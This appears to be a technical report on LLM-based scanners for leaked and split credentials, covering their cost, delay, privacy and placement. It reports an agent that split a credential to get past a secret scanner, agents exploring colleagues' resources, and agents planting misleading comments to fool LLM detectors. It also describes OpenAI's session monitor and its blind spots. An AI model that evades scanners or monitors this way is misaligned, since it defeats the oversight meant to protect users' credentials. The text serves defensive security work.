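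In *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps*, Alecci, Samhi and colleagues (2025) divided the work much as in the Acme example. Their tool, SecretLoc, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a list of all the fixed strings in an app's code and asked which might be secrets. The model then labeled each candidate after receiving the surrounding code. Together with a similar search of each app's text resources, this found 93% of the secrets known from an earlier study. The model also flagged some base64 strings, which the researchers decoded with an ordinary program and checked with regular expressions. This confirmed five Google keys, and later three more in apps that the earlier study had classed as clean. The results show that a model can flag a string without having worked out its value, although a scanner that decodes base64 by default could have found these keys without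 an LLM.

SecretLoc's first pass would be a poor way to look for split secrets, because the model receives the strings without the code that joins them. It might recognise `acme_7f3k` by its prefix, but it would have no way to connect that string with `9qd2x8mw4zpt`, perhaps thousands of entries away. In a trial on 96 apps, the researchers instead sent each string with its surrounding code from the start. This found only two more secrets, at about 100 times the cost, so the extra context was hardly worthwhile for whole keys. We can't infer much from this about split keys, because the surrounding code may be the only evidence that their fragments are connected.

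Studies of obfuscated code come closer to the problem of fragments, because obfuscation often hides a program's strings until it runs. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) applied 20 obfuscation techniques, one at a time, to the same piece of JavaScript. LLM-based tools recovered readable code better than traditional ones, though most tools failed completely on the two hardest techniques. Because the test used only one piece of code, it can't show how well the results would hold for other programs. The tools also had to do more than a secret scanner needs to, since a scanner can raise an alert by locating the fragments, without making the code around them readable.

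*CASCADE* (2025) describes Google's tool for recovering hidden strings in JavaScript, which combines LLMs with a compiler's internal representation of the code instead of relying on an LLM alone. Google uses such tools on suspected malware, where an analyst already has a reason to look for something hidden. A secret scanner mostly reads ordinary code, so false alarms matter more. *JsDeObsBench* reports that GPT-4o refused to process some malware samples, and secret scanning may face the same problem. If a model refuses to handle text that contains credentials, the scanner has to count the text as unchecked, not as clean.

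Other benchmarks test whether LLMs can predict a program's output, a task similar to joining the fragments of a secret. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) uses code from real projects. It compares five models that reason at length before answering, including Gemini 3 Pro, with counterparts that reason little or not at all. *CoRE* (2026) also checks the intermediate steps, because a model can reach the right output by wrong reasoning. It tests eight models, including GPT-5, on several programs that do the same thing in different ways.

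Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would not show that a model can find split secrets. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out the output of a given program, but a model used as a scanner has to find two significant lines among thousands. Ordinary software can often work out the output without a model.

### How much the model receives

A model can connect two fragments only if it receives both or has a record of the earlier one. The choice of input therefore limits how many split secrets it can find, however capable the model is.

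| The model receives | Splits it could reveal | Splits it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One file | Strings joined in the file, wrapped tokens, parts added at different times | Parts in two files, or in a file and a message |
| One change | Parts added together, even in different files | Parts added in separate changes |
| A whole session | Parts spread over files, commands, tool calls and messages | Parts from an earlier session or one that the record omits |

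A scanner that reads only single files or only single changes will miss splits that the other view could reveal. If an agent adds the halves of a key to two files in one commit, only the change contains both, whereas halves added to one file in separate commits appear together only in the file. In the Acme example, the model could guess from `deploy.yaml` alone that the values belong together, but it needs `report.py` to confirm that the program logs in with them.

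Some tools examine more context only when necessary. *Argus* (2025) presents a scanner in which several LLM agents first examine a string by itself, then the code around it, and then its role in the wider project. A regular expression match counts as evidence but doesn't decide the result. Checking in stages saves work on whole secrets, but a fragment may look so ordinary that the scanner stops after the first stage.

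A scanner also needs to read an agent's instruction files together with its code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. According to the study, the instructions and scripts can expose credentials "in ways that neither reveals alone". For example, a script might print a setting that is harmless in most projects, while the instructions tell the user to store a key there. The evidence of the leak is split even though the key is not, so a scanner that reads only scripts or only instructions would miss it for the same reason.

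SpecterOps warns that LLMs pay uneven attention to long documents and can miss items depending on their position, so DeepPass2 divides its input into passages of 300 to 400 tokens. This suits whole passwords, but it can make split secrets harder to find by putting their fragments in different passages. If a session of 20,000 tokens were divided into 50 passages, two randomly placed fragments would be in the same passage only about 2% of the time, though fragments are often closer together than random placement would put them.

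After an internal agent split a credential to get past a token scanner, OpenAI introduced a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The monitor looks for signs that an agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the agent explored other employees' computing resources without a good reason but failed to get in.

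OpenAI published no detection rates and doesn't say whether the replays included the split credential. All the new safeguards were active, so the monitor may not account for the whole result. The model also may not have repeated the same action in a replay. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but it relies partly on the same monitor to detect circumvention.

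The monitor also has information that a secret scanner may lack. In the original incident, the agent said in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor with access to those statements could raise an alarm without recognising either fragment. Another agent might not disclose its intent, and a programmer who splits a key to keep lines short has no evasion to disclose. Good results on deliberate evasion therefore would not show that the monitor can find accidental splits.

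### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could generate 200 synthetic secrets and put each one, once whole and once split, into realistic code or a realistic agent session. The secrets should be split in ordinary ways, such as across wrapped lines, strings joined in code, separate files, and successive changes. The researchers would know the right answers because they planted every secret, so they wouldn't need an LLM to help compile the answers. Gorijala used one for this.

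Each pair also needs a control that joins harmless strings in the same way, such as the parts of a web address. Otherwise a model that flagged every join would get a perfect score. Another control could place halves of two different keys near each other, to check that the model doesn't connect pieces just because they are close together.

Mishra's experiments on whole keys follow a similar principle. Moving a credential into a different line of code doesn't change what it is, so it shouldn't change a scanner's verdict. Splitting the credential shouldn't change the verdict either, as long as the program still builds the same value. If the model finds the whole key but misses the split one, the split is probably why.

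For a measured recall p on n independent cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 split secrets and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 4 percentage points. With 50 secrets, it would be about 8 points. Comparing the whole and split versions of each secret shows how much splitting lowers recall. If the model finds only the whole version in 30 of the 200 pairs and only the split version in 6, splitting has lowered recall by 24 out of 200, or 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

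These margins assume that the cases are independent. Mishra warns that hundreds of samples may amount to far fewer observations if they come from a handful of credential types, since a rule tends to treat every key of one type alike. An LLM is less uniform, but the problem remains. If 200 cases came from 10 types with 20 cases each, and results within a type had a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of cases would be:

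200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 42

The margin would then be about 9 points instead of 4. Researchers should therefore use many types of secret and many projects, with only a few cases from each. Running the same case several times would show how consistent the model is, but it wouldn't add independent cases.

The test needs more harmless controls than secrets. If the model raised no false alarms on 200 controls, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, in a project with 10,000 joined strings, of which 10 were split secrets, the model would raise about 150 false alarms while finding about 9 secrets. About 3,000 controls without a false alarm would be enough to show that the rate is below about 0.1%. Some of the controls should come from real code, because the ranking of scanners by false alarms reversed when Mishra moved from synthetic text to 292,527 lines of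 real code.

The researchers should score separately whether the model locates every fragment, reproduces the exact secret, and gives the right verdict. *CoRE* similarly checks intermediate steps as well as final answers. They could then pass the locations to an ordinary program that joins the fragments, and measure how much recall and precision improve. If models locate 90% of split secrets but reproduce only 60%, there would be a strong case for leaving the joining to a program. If they rarely locate the fragments, a better joining program won't help.

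Repeating the test separately with one file, one change and the whole session would show how much each view contributes. A version with uninformative variable names would show how much the model depends on labels like `acme_key_start`. The same cases should also go through constant folding and a search for known secrets, since an LLM adds recall only where those methods miss a secret.

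## What does an LLM scanner cost, and what new risks does it bring?

The more text a model receives, the more fragments it can connect, but the more each scan costs. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a day, and each takes 5,000 tokens to read with some surrounding code. At an assumed price of $2 per million input tokens, the daily cost is:

10,000 × 5,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $100

If the company instead has the model read 10,000 whole sessions of 500,000 tokens each, the same calculation gives $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year.

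Even that assumes the model reads each session once, after it ends. A monitor that can pause an agent has to read the session while the agent is working. If a session has 100 steps of 5,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far after each step, it reads 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 25 million tokens per session.

Prices vary widely between models. *MalTotal* (2026), a study of how to find malicious code in millions of repositories, based its costs on a DeepSeek price of $0.27 per million tokens. The table uses both prices.

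| What the model reads each day | Tokens | At $2 per million | At $0.27 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 changes | 50 million | $100 | $13.50 |
| 10,000 sessions, once each | 5 billion | $10,000 | $1,350 |
| 10,000 sessions, reread after every step | 252.5 billion | $505,000 | $68,175 |

Caching saves the most when the scanner rereads earlier steps. Many providers charge less for the opening text of a prompt if they have processed it recently. If those tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the $505,000 falls to $59,500. The discount hardly affects the other two rows, because their only repeated text is the scanner's instructions. A cheaper design gives the model only the newest step and a short summary of the earlier ones. With 1,000-token summaries, this would cost about $12,000 a day, plus the cost of writing the summaries. However, a summary may leave out a harmless-looking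 string that turns out to be the first half of a key.

Scanning only a sample of sessions reduces cost and recall in proportion. If the model reads one session in ten and finds 90% of the secrets in those sessions, it finds 9% of the total. That is enough to estimate how often agents leak secrets, but not to catch most leaks. A team could instead scan only the sessions in which an agent was given a credential, but this would miss a password that the agent came across in a file.

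Smaller models can save much more. GitHub cut its model's running costs by more than 98% by replacing its LLM system with a small classifier, according to Help Net Security. But the classifier reads only short candidates, so the saving doesn't apply to reading whole sessions.

Providers also charge for output tokens, usually several times more than for input tokens. At an assumed $10 per million output tokens, a 50-token verdict on each of the 10,000 changes adds $5 a day. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, output costs about $200 a day, twice as much as input. Entro chose models that don't reason at length for its scanner, partly because the extra tokens slow down long scans.

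*MalTotal* found that cost depended heavily on whether the LLM scanned whole repositories, single files or selected snippets. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), which compared LLM methods with traditional tools for finding security flaws, reports that cost also depends heavily on the prompts and on how the steps fit together. A team therefore can't predict its bill from the token price alone.

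Reviewing false alarms may cost more than running the model. Ahmed and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 1.7% in real repositories. At that rate, scanning 10,000 changes a day would produce about 170 false alarms. If each takes five minutes to check, that adds about 14 hours of work a day to the $100 spent on tokens.

### Delay and capacity

Pattern scanners are fast enough to run on every change without a noticeable delay, but the speed of LLM scanners depends on the model and how much it has to read and write. Rahman and colleagues timed their fine-tuned models on 3,000 candidates, processed one after another on a single high-end consumer graphics card. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three general models on a local server, with each searching 224 whole files for security flaws. *PRISM* (2026) proposes a lightweight method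 for stopping teams of agents from leaking secrets as they write and compares it with an LLM that judges the agents' output.

| Method | What it checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Token efficiency test in Betterleaks | One string | 0.000012 seconds |
| GitHub's new classifier | A batch of candidates | Under 0.002 seconds |
| *PRISM*'s own method | One agent task | 0.0055 seconds on average |
| Rahman and colleagues' models | One candidate with nearby text | 0.19 seconds on average |
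| General models on a local server | One file | 30 to 90 seconds |
| LLM judge in *PRISM* | One agent task | 1,849 seconds on average |

The tests used different hardware and different amounts of text, so only very large differences are meaningful. The LLM judge took half an hour per task on average and over 14 hours in the worst case, on hardware much more powerful than a single graphics card. One model call normally takes far less time, so the judge probably made many calls or produced long outputs. The comparison also comes from researchers promoting their own method.

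The general models needed 672 calls and 10 to 12 hours to scan the 224 files. All three also commonly raised false alarms about code that loads its secrets from a separate settings file, which is a standard way to keep secrets out of code. Another false alarm was `calendar.MONDAY`, Python's built-in constant for a day of the week.

GitGuardian reduced the delay by running its existing detection engine first, so that only 300,000 snippets a day reach a small fine-tuned model. Pradeilles, a machine learning engineer there, says the system scans about 10 million documents a day, or 116 a second. At an average of 500 tokens each, that is 5 billion tokens a day, which he considered too much for an outside service such as OpenAI's. At $2 per million tokens, that volume would cost $10,000 a day.

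At Rahman and colleagues' speed, one graphics card could process 300,000 candidates in 16 hours. Scanning all 10 million documents would require at least 23 cards running continuously, and probably more, because a document is usually longer than a candidate and its nearby text.

GitHub says that switching to a small classifier cut its median scan time by 86%. The slowest scans may have improved by more or less than that. Help Net Security reports that using the classifier to block secrets before they enter a repository will consume AI credits, the unit GitHub uses to charge customers for AI features.

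A scanner also needs enough capacity at busy times. GitHub's earlier LLM system scanned new commits, which arrive mostly during working hours. It also scanned a project's full history whenever an administrator switched the feature on. GitHub first gave each kind of work a fixed limit. If both had a limit of 50 requests a second, a large history scan at night could use only 50 while the other 50 went unused. GitHub replaced the fixed limits with ranges, so that each kind of work can borrow idle capacity but not take all of it.

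When capacity runs short, the simplest solution is to skip some text. GitHub skips code files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in their path, which may exclude more files than developers expect. If the rule matches those letters anywhere in the path, it also excludes `latest/config.py` and `inspector.py`. A newer GitHub feature, which looks for security flaws in existing code, selects files and functions to examine within a time limit, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026).

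Timeouts can also leave gaps. Entro's system falls back on its rules if the model takes too long, returns an unexpected output or isn't confident. This is safer than no scan, but it will miss passwords and split secrets that only the model could find. In all these cases, the scanner's report should list the text that the model didn't read.

### Extra copies of the secret

A candidate filter that uses an outside model sends another company the strings most likely to be secrets, along with code that shows what they unlock. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that credentials should stay out of a model's input. It cites a June 2024 incident in which the AI hosting company Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to customers' stored secrets and advised customers to replace their keys. The paper notes that the incident doesn't prove every secret was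 stolen or used. An LLM scanner's records are also an attractive target, because they collect many credentials in one place.

The added risk of sending an agent's session to an LLM scanner depends on who has already received it. If the agent runs on a provider's model, that provider already has the session, so sending it there again for scanning creates another copy but adds no new recipient. Using a different provider for the scan creates another copy and also exposes the session to a new recipient.

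A provider's retention terms determine how long it keeps prompts and replies, who can read them, and whether it may train models on them. They matter because leaked secrets often keep working for a long time. Help Net Security reports that manually revoking an exposed secret takes about 40 days on average, and more than 90 days in about one case in five. A provider that deletes prompts after 30 days could hold a working key for all 30. If the model wrongly labels a secret as harmless, nobody has a reason to replace it, so the provider's copy may remain usable for as long as the provider keeps it.

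The scanner can also leak secrets inside the company. Engineers often log prompts to find out why a model made a mistake, and those logs contain the scanned text. A model that explains its verdict may also quote the secret, which then ends up in an alert email or ticket. Entro's model avoids quoting the secret by marking only where it starts and ends. This also shortens the output and makes copying errors less likely.

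Running the model locally keeps the text away from outside companies. Rahman and colleagues trained their models on a single workstation, and Wiz designed its small model to run on standard processors. GitHub's new classifier will also come with the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers. It needs no outside model or network connection there, according to *GitHub dùng AI tìm mật khẩu bị lộ ngay trong hệ thống*, a Vietnamese news report based on GitHub's documentation. A local model still produces logs and alerts, which the company has to protect.

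Masking can hide a secret before the text leaves the company only if a program has already found it. The developers of Betterleaks plan to pass anonymized candidates to a local or remote model in a later version, according to Help Net Security. But an LLM that reads the text directly is meant to find secrets that the first scanner missed, and those reach the model unmasked.

A program could mask every string instead, but this can remove the evidence that two pieces belong together. Take the invented Acme key again, this time in two files and with uninformative names:

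```
a = "acme_7f3k"
b = "9qd2x8mw4zpt"
```

The prefix shows that the first string belongs to an Acme key. The strings have 9 and 12 characters, which add up to 21, the length of a complete key. If the program replaces each string with eight asterisks, it removes both clues. Names like `acme_key_start` and `acme_key_rest` would still help, but the names in this example don't.

A more careful program could replace each value with a label that describes it:

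```
a = VALUE_1 (acme_ and 4 more characters)
b = VALUE_2 (12 lower-case letters and digits)
```

The outside model could then flag values 1 and 2 as possibly belonging together, and a local program could join the originals and run the Acme rule. If the program gives the same value the same label everywhere, the model can also track that value across files. This masking reveals something about each value's format, but far less than sending the value itself would. It works poorly for passwords, because a description such as "6 lower-case letters" fits `kettle` and thousands of harmless words. No published test appears to compare these ways of masking on split secrets.

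### Text that changes the verdict

An LLM scanner may follow instructions in the files it scans, because the model receives its own instructions and the scanned text in the same form. This is called prompt injection. A pattern scanner doesn't have this risk, because it only matches characters. Text can also mislead a model without containing an instruction, for example if a comment describes a working key as a placeholder. This can happen by accident if a developer replaces a sample key with a real one and forgets to update the comment.

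*ALIBI* (2026) tested LLM security-flaw detectors against a coding agent that deliberately introduced flaws and added misleading comments. The comments could change a detector's verdict without affecting what the program did. The attack worked better when the agent could revise its comments in response to the detector's reasoning. A scanner that explains its verdicts in detail to whoever submitted the text may therefore help an agent evade it. But developers need to know why a scanner flagged their work. One compromise is to give them the location and type of the suspected secret and show the model's reasoning only to security staff.

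*ALIBI* also found that changing the detector's prompt, such as by telling it to ignore misleading comments, gave only limited protection against an attacker who adapted. Isolating parts of the system from each other, and removing or cleaning comments before the model reads the code, worked substantially better.

Removing comments can make a scanner miss secrets, a problem that doesn't arise when it is looking for flaws in the program's behaviour. People put passwords in comments, and a comment may be the only sign that two strings form one key. A pattern scanner can still check the original text for whole secrets, but it won't catch split ones. Comments are even harder to remove from chat messages and logs, which have no clear boundary between comments and other text.

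*CodeSentinel* (2026) tries to be more selective. It uses the code's syntax tree to locate suspicious passages, scores them, and alters parts of the tree before the code reaches the model. In its tests, this made attacks less successful and kept harmless code usable. However, it cleans one piece of code at a time and doesn't fully handle many files, long agent sessions, or instructions spread over several places, which is where an LLM would be most useful for finding split secrets. Cleaning can also rename variables, which could turn `acme_key_start` into a meaningless name.

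A team can test whether its own scanner is easy to influence. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) gave models the same files, task and output format with five different prompts: one neutral, two suggesting weakly or strongly that the code contained a flaw, and two suggesting weakly or strongly that it didn't. A similar test for secrets could use files with known answers and count how many verdicts change when only the framing does, since each such change is a sign of weakness.

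If a scanner's model can open web pages or run commands, text in a scanned file might induce it to send secrets elsewhere. The model needs neither ability, so a team can leave both out. If it can return only a verdict and a location, the worst result of manipulated text is a wrong verdict.

### Verdicts that change

An LLM's verdict on the same secret, unlike a pattern scanner's, can change for several reasons.

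Models that generate text usually choose each token partly at random. Rahman and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum, but that can't prevent the inconsistencies they found between contexts, because changing the context changes the input. Asking the same question many times, as GitHub tried, makes the answers more consistent but multiplies the cost. Small classifiers such as GitHub's vary less between runs because they calculate a score instead of generating text.

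Changing the prompt or the model can also change a scanner's verdicts. GitHub found that even small changes to a prompt could shift a model's behaviour, and warns that a new model may do better on one category of secret and worse on another. These differences may not show up in the total score. Suppose an old model and a new one each find 900 of 1,000 known secrets. The new model may have found 40 that the old one missed and missed 40 that the old one found, leaving recall at 90%. If each secret represents a different kind of leak, the scanner now misses 40 kinds it used to catch. A team should compare the two models' verdicts on each secret before it upgrades.

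Unstable verdicts are a particular problem for a scanner that blocks changes. Suppose the model catches a certain secret in 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.9ᵏ

If an LLM scanner has a 10% chance of missing a secret on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one miss is 41% over 5 attempts and 65% over 10. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but an agent that keeps editing and resubmitting its work could still get a secret past the scanner by accident. The scanner can prevent some of these leaks by storing a keyed hash of each value it flags, so that it can block the same value next time without calling the model again. Split or encoded copies won't match the stored hash, so the model still has to check them.

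The opposite error frustrates developers. An unchanged file that passed on Monday may fail on Tuesday because someone changed the prompt. Black Duck, which sells a pattern-based scanner, argues that a company enforcing one policy across hundreds of repositories needs predictable results that it can explain to developers and auditors. Black Duck has a commercial interest in this argument, but a developer can test the rule behind a pattern-based alert, whereas a model's explanation may be about the wrong string.

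A team can make an LLM's verdicts auditable by logging the prompt, model and settings behind each one and keeping old configurations, as GitHub does for its test runs. It should also record which text the model received, but saving the text itself would create another store of secrets. For code in a repository, the team can save the commit ID and line numbers instead and use them to recover the text later. Chat messages and tool calls have no such reference, so the team has to keep an encrypted copy or accept that it can't repeat the check.

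If a provider changes or withdraws a hosted model, an auditor may be unable to reproduce the model's earlier verdicts, even with a complete record. With a local model, the team can save the model file and run the old version again.

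## How should the two kinds of scanner be combined?

A team can run a pattern scanner and an LLM scanner in series or in parallel. In series, the pattern scanner picks out candidates and the LLM classifies them, so only text that both flag raises an alert. In parallel, both scan the text and either can raise an alert.

A series arrangement removes false alarms, so precision usually rises. Recall can't rise, because the LLM acts only as a candidate filter. A parallel arrangement raises recall but adds one scanner's false alarms to the other's. Suppose the pattern scanner finds 80% of secrets and the LLM recognises 90% of those it receives. If their mistakes are independent, recall is:

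- in series, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%
- in parallel, 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 98%

Some secrets, such as weak passwords, are hard for both scanners to detect, so in practice the two figures would be closer together. But if a secret's fragments match no pattern, only the parallel arrangement can catch it.

Many commercial products use the series arrangement. *Hybrid AI Agent for Secrets Detection* (Sanket, 2025) describes one from DeepSource, which sells code-checking software. In the company's benchmark, adding a model cut false alarms from 222 to 16, with 97% precision and 96.3% recall. If all these figures come from the same test, the model kept about 517 real secrets and discarded about 20. Sanket also claims the system catches secrets that pattern matching alone would miss, but a model that checks only pattern matches can't do that.

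### Precision when secrets are rare

In series, the pattern scanner discards most of the harmless text before the LLM starts. This greatly affects precision, which depends on the share of items that are secrets (b), recall (r) and the share of harmless items that raise a false alarm (f):

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The best model that Rahman and colleagues tested had a recall of 97.5% and a false alarm rate of 0.27%. The table applies those rates to 100,000 items.

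| Share of items that are secrets | Secrets found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5% (SecretBench's candidates) | 15,092 | 225 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 975 | 264 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 266 | 27% |

The top row resembles a series arrangement, in which regular expressions have already picked out the candidates. A scanner working in parallel reads ordinary text directly, and secrets are much rarer there, so its precision could be closer to that in the bottom row.

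The 27% precision estimate is very uncertain because the test produced only 4 false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.07% to 0.68%, which would put precision between 57% and 13%. The rate may also differ on other text, because every string in the test had matched a regular expression. Most ordinary lines are easier to dismiss than those strings, but a long message contains many strings that could each cause a false alarm. Ahmed and colleagues' model, at 87% recall, raised false alarms on 1.7% of harmless issue reports from real repositories. If one in 1,000 reports contained a secret, its precision would be only about 5%.

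A team can recover some precision by having a program join the fragments that the direct reader reports and match the result against known formats. This check wouldn't work for passwords. As an invented example, suppose it removes 95% of the false alarms in the bottom row and loses 10% of the real secrets. About 88 secrets and 13 false alarms would remain, a precision of 87%.

### How much recall a direct reader adds

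The benefit of a direct reader depends on how many secrets are split, which nobody has measured. The following figures are all invented. Suppose 1,000 secrets are about to leak and 20 of them (2%) are split. The pattern scanner finds 10% of the split ones, and an LLM working in parallel finds 60% of the rest. Together they find 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64%. Total recall rises by:

0.02 × (0.64 − 0.10) = 0.0108

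That is about one percentage point, or 11 more secrets. If the direct reader also raised recall on whole secrets from 80% to 85%, it would catch another 49. On these figures, catching whole passwords that match no pattern would be a better reason to run the direct reader than catching split secrets.

The answer changes if agents react to a block by splitting the secret, as one did at OpenAI. In the same example, the pattern scanner blocks 80% of the 980 whole secrets, or 784. The next table shows the results if agents resubmit some of those 784 in pieces. It counts only the LLM scanner's effect on split secrets.

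| Share of blocked secrets resubmitted in pieces | Split secrets | Leaks with the pattern scanner alone | Leaks with an LLM in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 214 | 203 |
| 5% | 59 | 249 | 217 |
| 25% | 216 | 390 | 274 |

If agents resubmit a quarter of the blocked secrets in pieces, the direct reader prevents more than 100 leaks instead of 11. The table counts only one retry per secret. If the scanners catch 64% of attempts independently, an agent that tries three times has a 1 − 0.64³, or 74%, chance of getting the secret through. The software that runs the agent should therefore limit retries and hand the task to a person after a second block.

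### Running the direct reader only when needed

A block is a good signal to start the direct reader, because a deliberate split is most likely just afterwards. Reading only the sessions that contain a block also costs less. If 200 of 10,000 daily sessions contain one, reading those 200 once would cost $200 a day at the earlier prices, compared with $10,000 for all 10,000.

After a block, the software also knows which value the agent tried to submit. It can search the rest of the session for pieces of that value, as in known-value matching, without calling a model. The LLM is then needed mainly for pieces that the agent has encoded, reordered or cut very short.

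This trigger misses accidental splits, which raise no alert, and agents that split a secret before anything has blocked them. The direct reader should therefore also run before risky actions, such as making a repository public, uploading files outside the company, or adding an exemption to the scanner's settings. A team can also send it a small random sample of other sessions to estimate how many leaks these triggers miss.

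### Where to scan, and when to block

A scanner can block an action, ask a person, or raise an alert and let the work continue. Blocking makes sense on average if precision exceeds:

cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a leak)

If a wrong block wastes 10 minutes and a leak takes four hours to clean up, the minimum precision is 10 / (10 + 240), or 4%. A direct reader with 27% precision is well above that. But nearly three in four of its blocks would be wrong, and developers used to wrong blocks will start overriding the correct ones too. The formula doesn't account for this, so a scanner that blocks automatically needs much higher precision than 4%.

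The arrangement below takes this into account, along with the speed of each scanner. The pattern scanner is fast enough to run everywhere.

| Place | What an LLM scanner can add | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before a tool call runs | A small classifier; a direct reader for risky calls | Block known formats sent to the wrong place; ask about unclear cases |
| At commit | A small classifier | Block |
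| At push | A small classifier | Block; a person approves exceptions |
| In review | A direct reader | Comment and hold the merge |
| On outgoing text | A direct reader for messages that leave the company | Mask known formats; ask about the rest |
| Afterwards, on logs | A direct reader for selected sessions | Alert and replace the secret |

The earliest place to stop a leak is before a tool call. Sonar says its scanner checks a file on the developer's machine in about 100 milliseconds, before the agent sends the contents to a model. Depending on the agent, the scanner covers the developer's prompts, the files the agent reads, or both. Sonar argues that a fixed rule should block secrets, and that catching a secret shouldn't depend on the model that is about to transmit it. That is a good reason not to rely on the agent's own model, but a separate classifier on the same machine can still check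 whether a string is a password without sending it anywhere.

Blocking every call that contains a secret would stop legitimate work, since an agent may need a password to query a database. The decision to block should therefore depend on the destination as well as the secret. The software can allow a call that sends a database password to its own database, but it should block one that sends the same password to an unfamiliar website. If the destination is unclear, the software can ask the developer.

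A secret caught at commit is easy to remove because the code is still on the developer's machine. Teams can install a git hook, a small program that git runs before it saves or sends a commit. Sonar's *Secrets detection* describes two kinds of hook that run before a push. One reads the commits themselves, and the other reads the current copies of the changed files. Only the first can catch a key that an agent commits and then deletes in the next commit.

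Agents can also request a scan. According to @IT's *AIで「うっかりコミット」による機密情報漏えいを防ぐ GitHub MCPの新機能* (2026), GitHub began a public preview in March in which a coding agent sends its uncommitted changes to GitHub's scanner and gets back the location of each secret. The agent does this when the user asks, so a team can't rely on it to stop leaks. GitHub's Copilot coding agent automatically scans the code it writes. Help Net Security reports that if the scan finds a problem, the agent attempts a fix and describes it in the pull request. A reviewer should check that the fix removed the secret and didn't just move it or split it into fragments.

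**At push.** Hooks run on the developer's machine, where a person or agent may be able to disable them, so the server that receives the code should scan it again. GitHub's push protection does this, but according to Help Net Security, it blocks only about 30% of newly detected secrets before they enter the repository's history. GitHub finds the rest after exposure. GitHub's new classifier is fast enough to run before the push finishes. A team can use the classifier's score both to block pushes and to raise alerts afterwards, and can set a stricter threshold for blocking.

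Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue* reports that Truffle Security searched a large public collection of GitHub code and found 543,699 credentials that still worked. Of these, 260 were GitHub tokens and 51,067 were logins for MongoDB databases. By default, GitHub's push protection blocks many access tokens but not database logins. This difference would be expected if blocking works for the formats it covers, but it could also arise because GitHub tokens are revoked faster or expire earlier. Developers can override a block on a public repository, but an agent should need a person's approval to do so.

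**In review.** A pull request usually waits minutes or hours for a reviewer, so an LLM that reads the code directly has time to examine the whole change and related files. It can find two halves of a key in different files, which a classifier that judges one candidate at a time can't. An alert from the LLM can block the merge until someone responds. But in a public repository, the proposed change is already visible to everyone, so the team should replace the secret without waiting for the review.

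Chat replies, issue comments and uploads can leave the company without passing through git. A pattern scanner can mask secrets in known formats with very little delay. An LLM that reads the text directly may take seconds or longer, which is acceptable for a public post but annoying for every line of a chat. If it flags a possible split secret, the software can hold the message and show a person where the fragments are.

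Scanning logs afterwards can't prevent a leak, but it can shorten the time a secret stays usable. GitGuardian sells a tool that scans prompt histories, tool output and agent configuration files on developers' machines. The company says in Help Net Security's *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints* (2026) that the tool processes 500,000 files in under three minutes. A scan that fast can run every day. An LLM can then spend hours reading selected sessions directly, looking for fragments of secrets spread over several files, commands and messages.

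### When the model is unavailable

A team should decide in advance what happens if the LLM is overloaded or offline. The pattern scanner can keep running and blocking, since it doesn't depend on the model. It is harder to decide what to do with text that only the LLM would have checked. If the model is available 99% of the time and 10,000 changes arrive evenly through the day, about 100 of them will arrive while it is unavailable.

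When the LLM scanner is unavailable, whether to allow an action should depend on whether someone can undo it. The software can allow a commit on a developer's machine and queue it for scanning later, but it should hold a public upload until the model is available again or a person approves it. The queue needs its own record so that nobody mistakes unscanned text for clean text. The software should also hold an action if the scanner times out just after a block, because an agent could cause the timeout, even unintentionally, by resubmitting its work in a very long file.

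### Keeping secrets away from agents

Prevention works for both whole and split secrets, because an agent can't leak a key it never receives, and an expired key does little harm.

One method is to put a proxy, a program that passes requests along, between the agent and the service. To fetch a report from the invented Acme service, for example:

1. The agent sends the proxy a request with no key in it.
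2. The proxy checks that the agent has permission to make this request.
3. It adds the Acme key and sends the request to Acme.
4. It removes any copy of the key from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.

If a proxy keeps a key out of the agent's session, the key can't appear in the transcript, a commit or a chat reply. Keeping 100 of the 1,000 secrets in the earlier example away from agents would prevent up to 100 leaks, compared with the 11 that the direct reader caught when agents didn't retry.

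The agent can still misuse any access the proxy gives it, so the list of permitted requests has to be short. An attacker who breaks into the proxy may get every key at once. The proxy also doesn't protect a password that the agent finds in a project file or creates itself, so the team still needs scanners.

Teams can also limit what each credential allows and how long it lasts. A credential might let an agent read one database but not change it or open any other. GitHub calls long-lived credentials some of the most common and dangerous secrets to leak, because they can stay unnoticed for months or years. The working credentials that Truffle Security found had been exposed for a median of more than two years. GitGuardian's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* (2026) recommends shortening the lifetime of any credential that a team can't remove from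 a machine.

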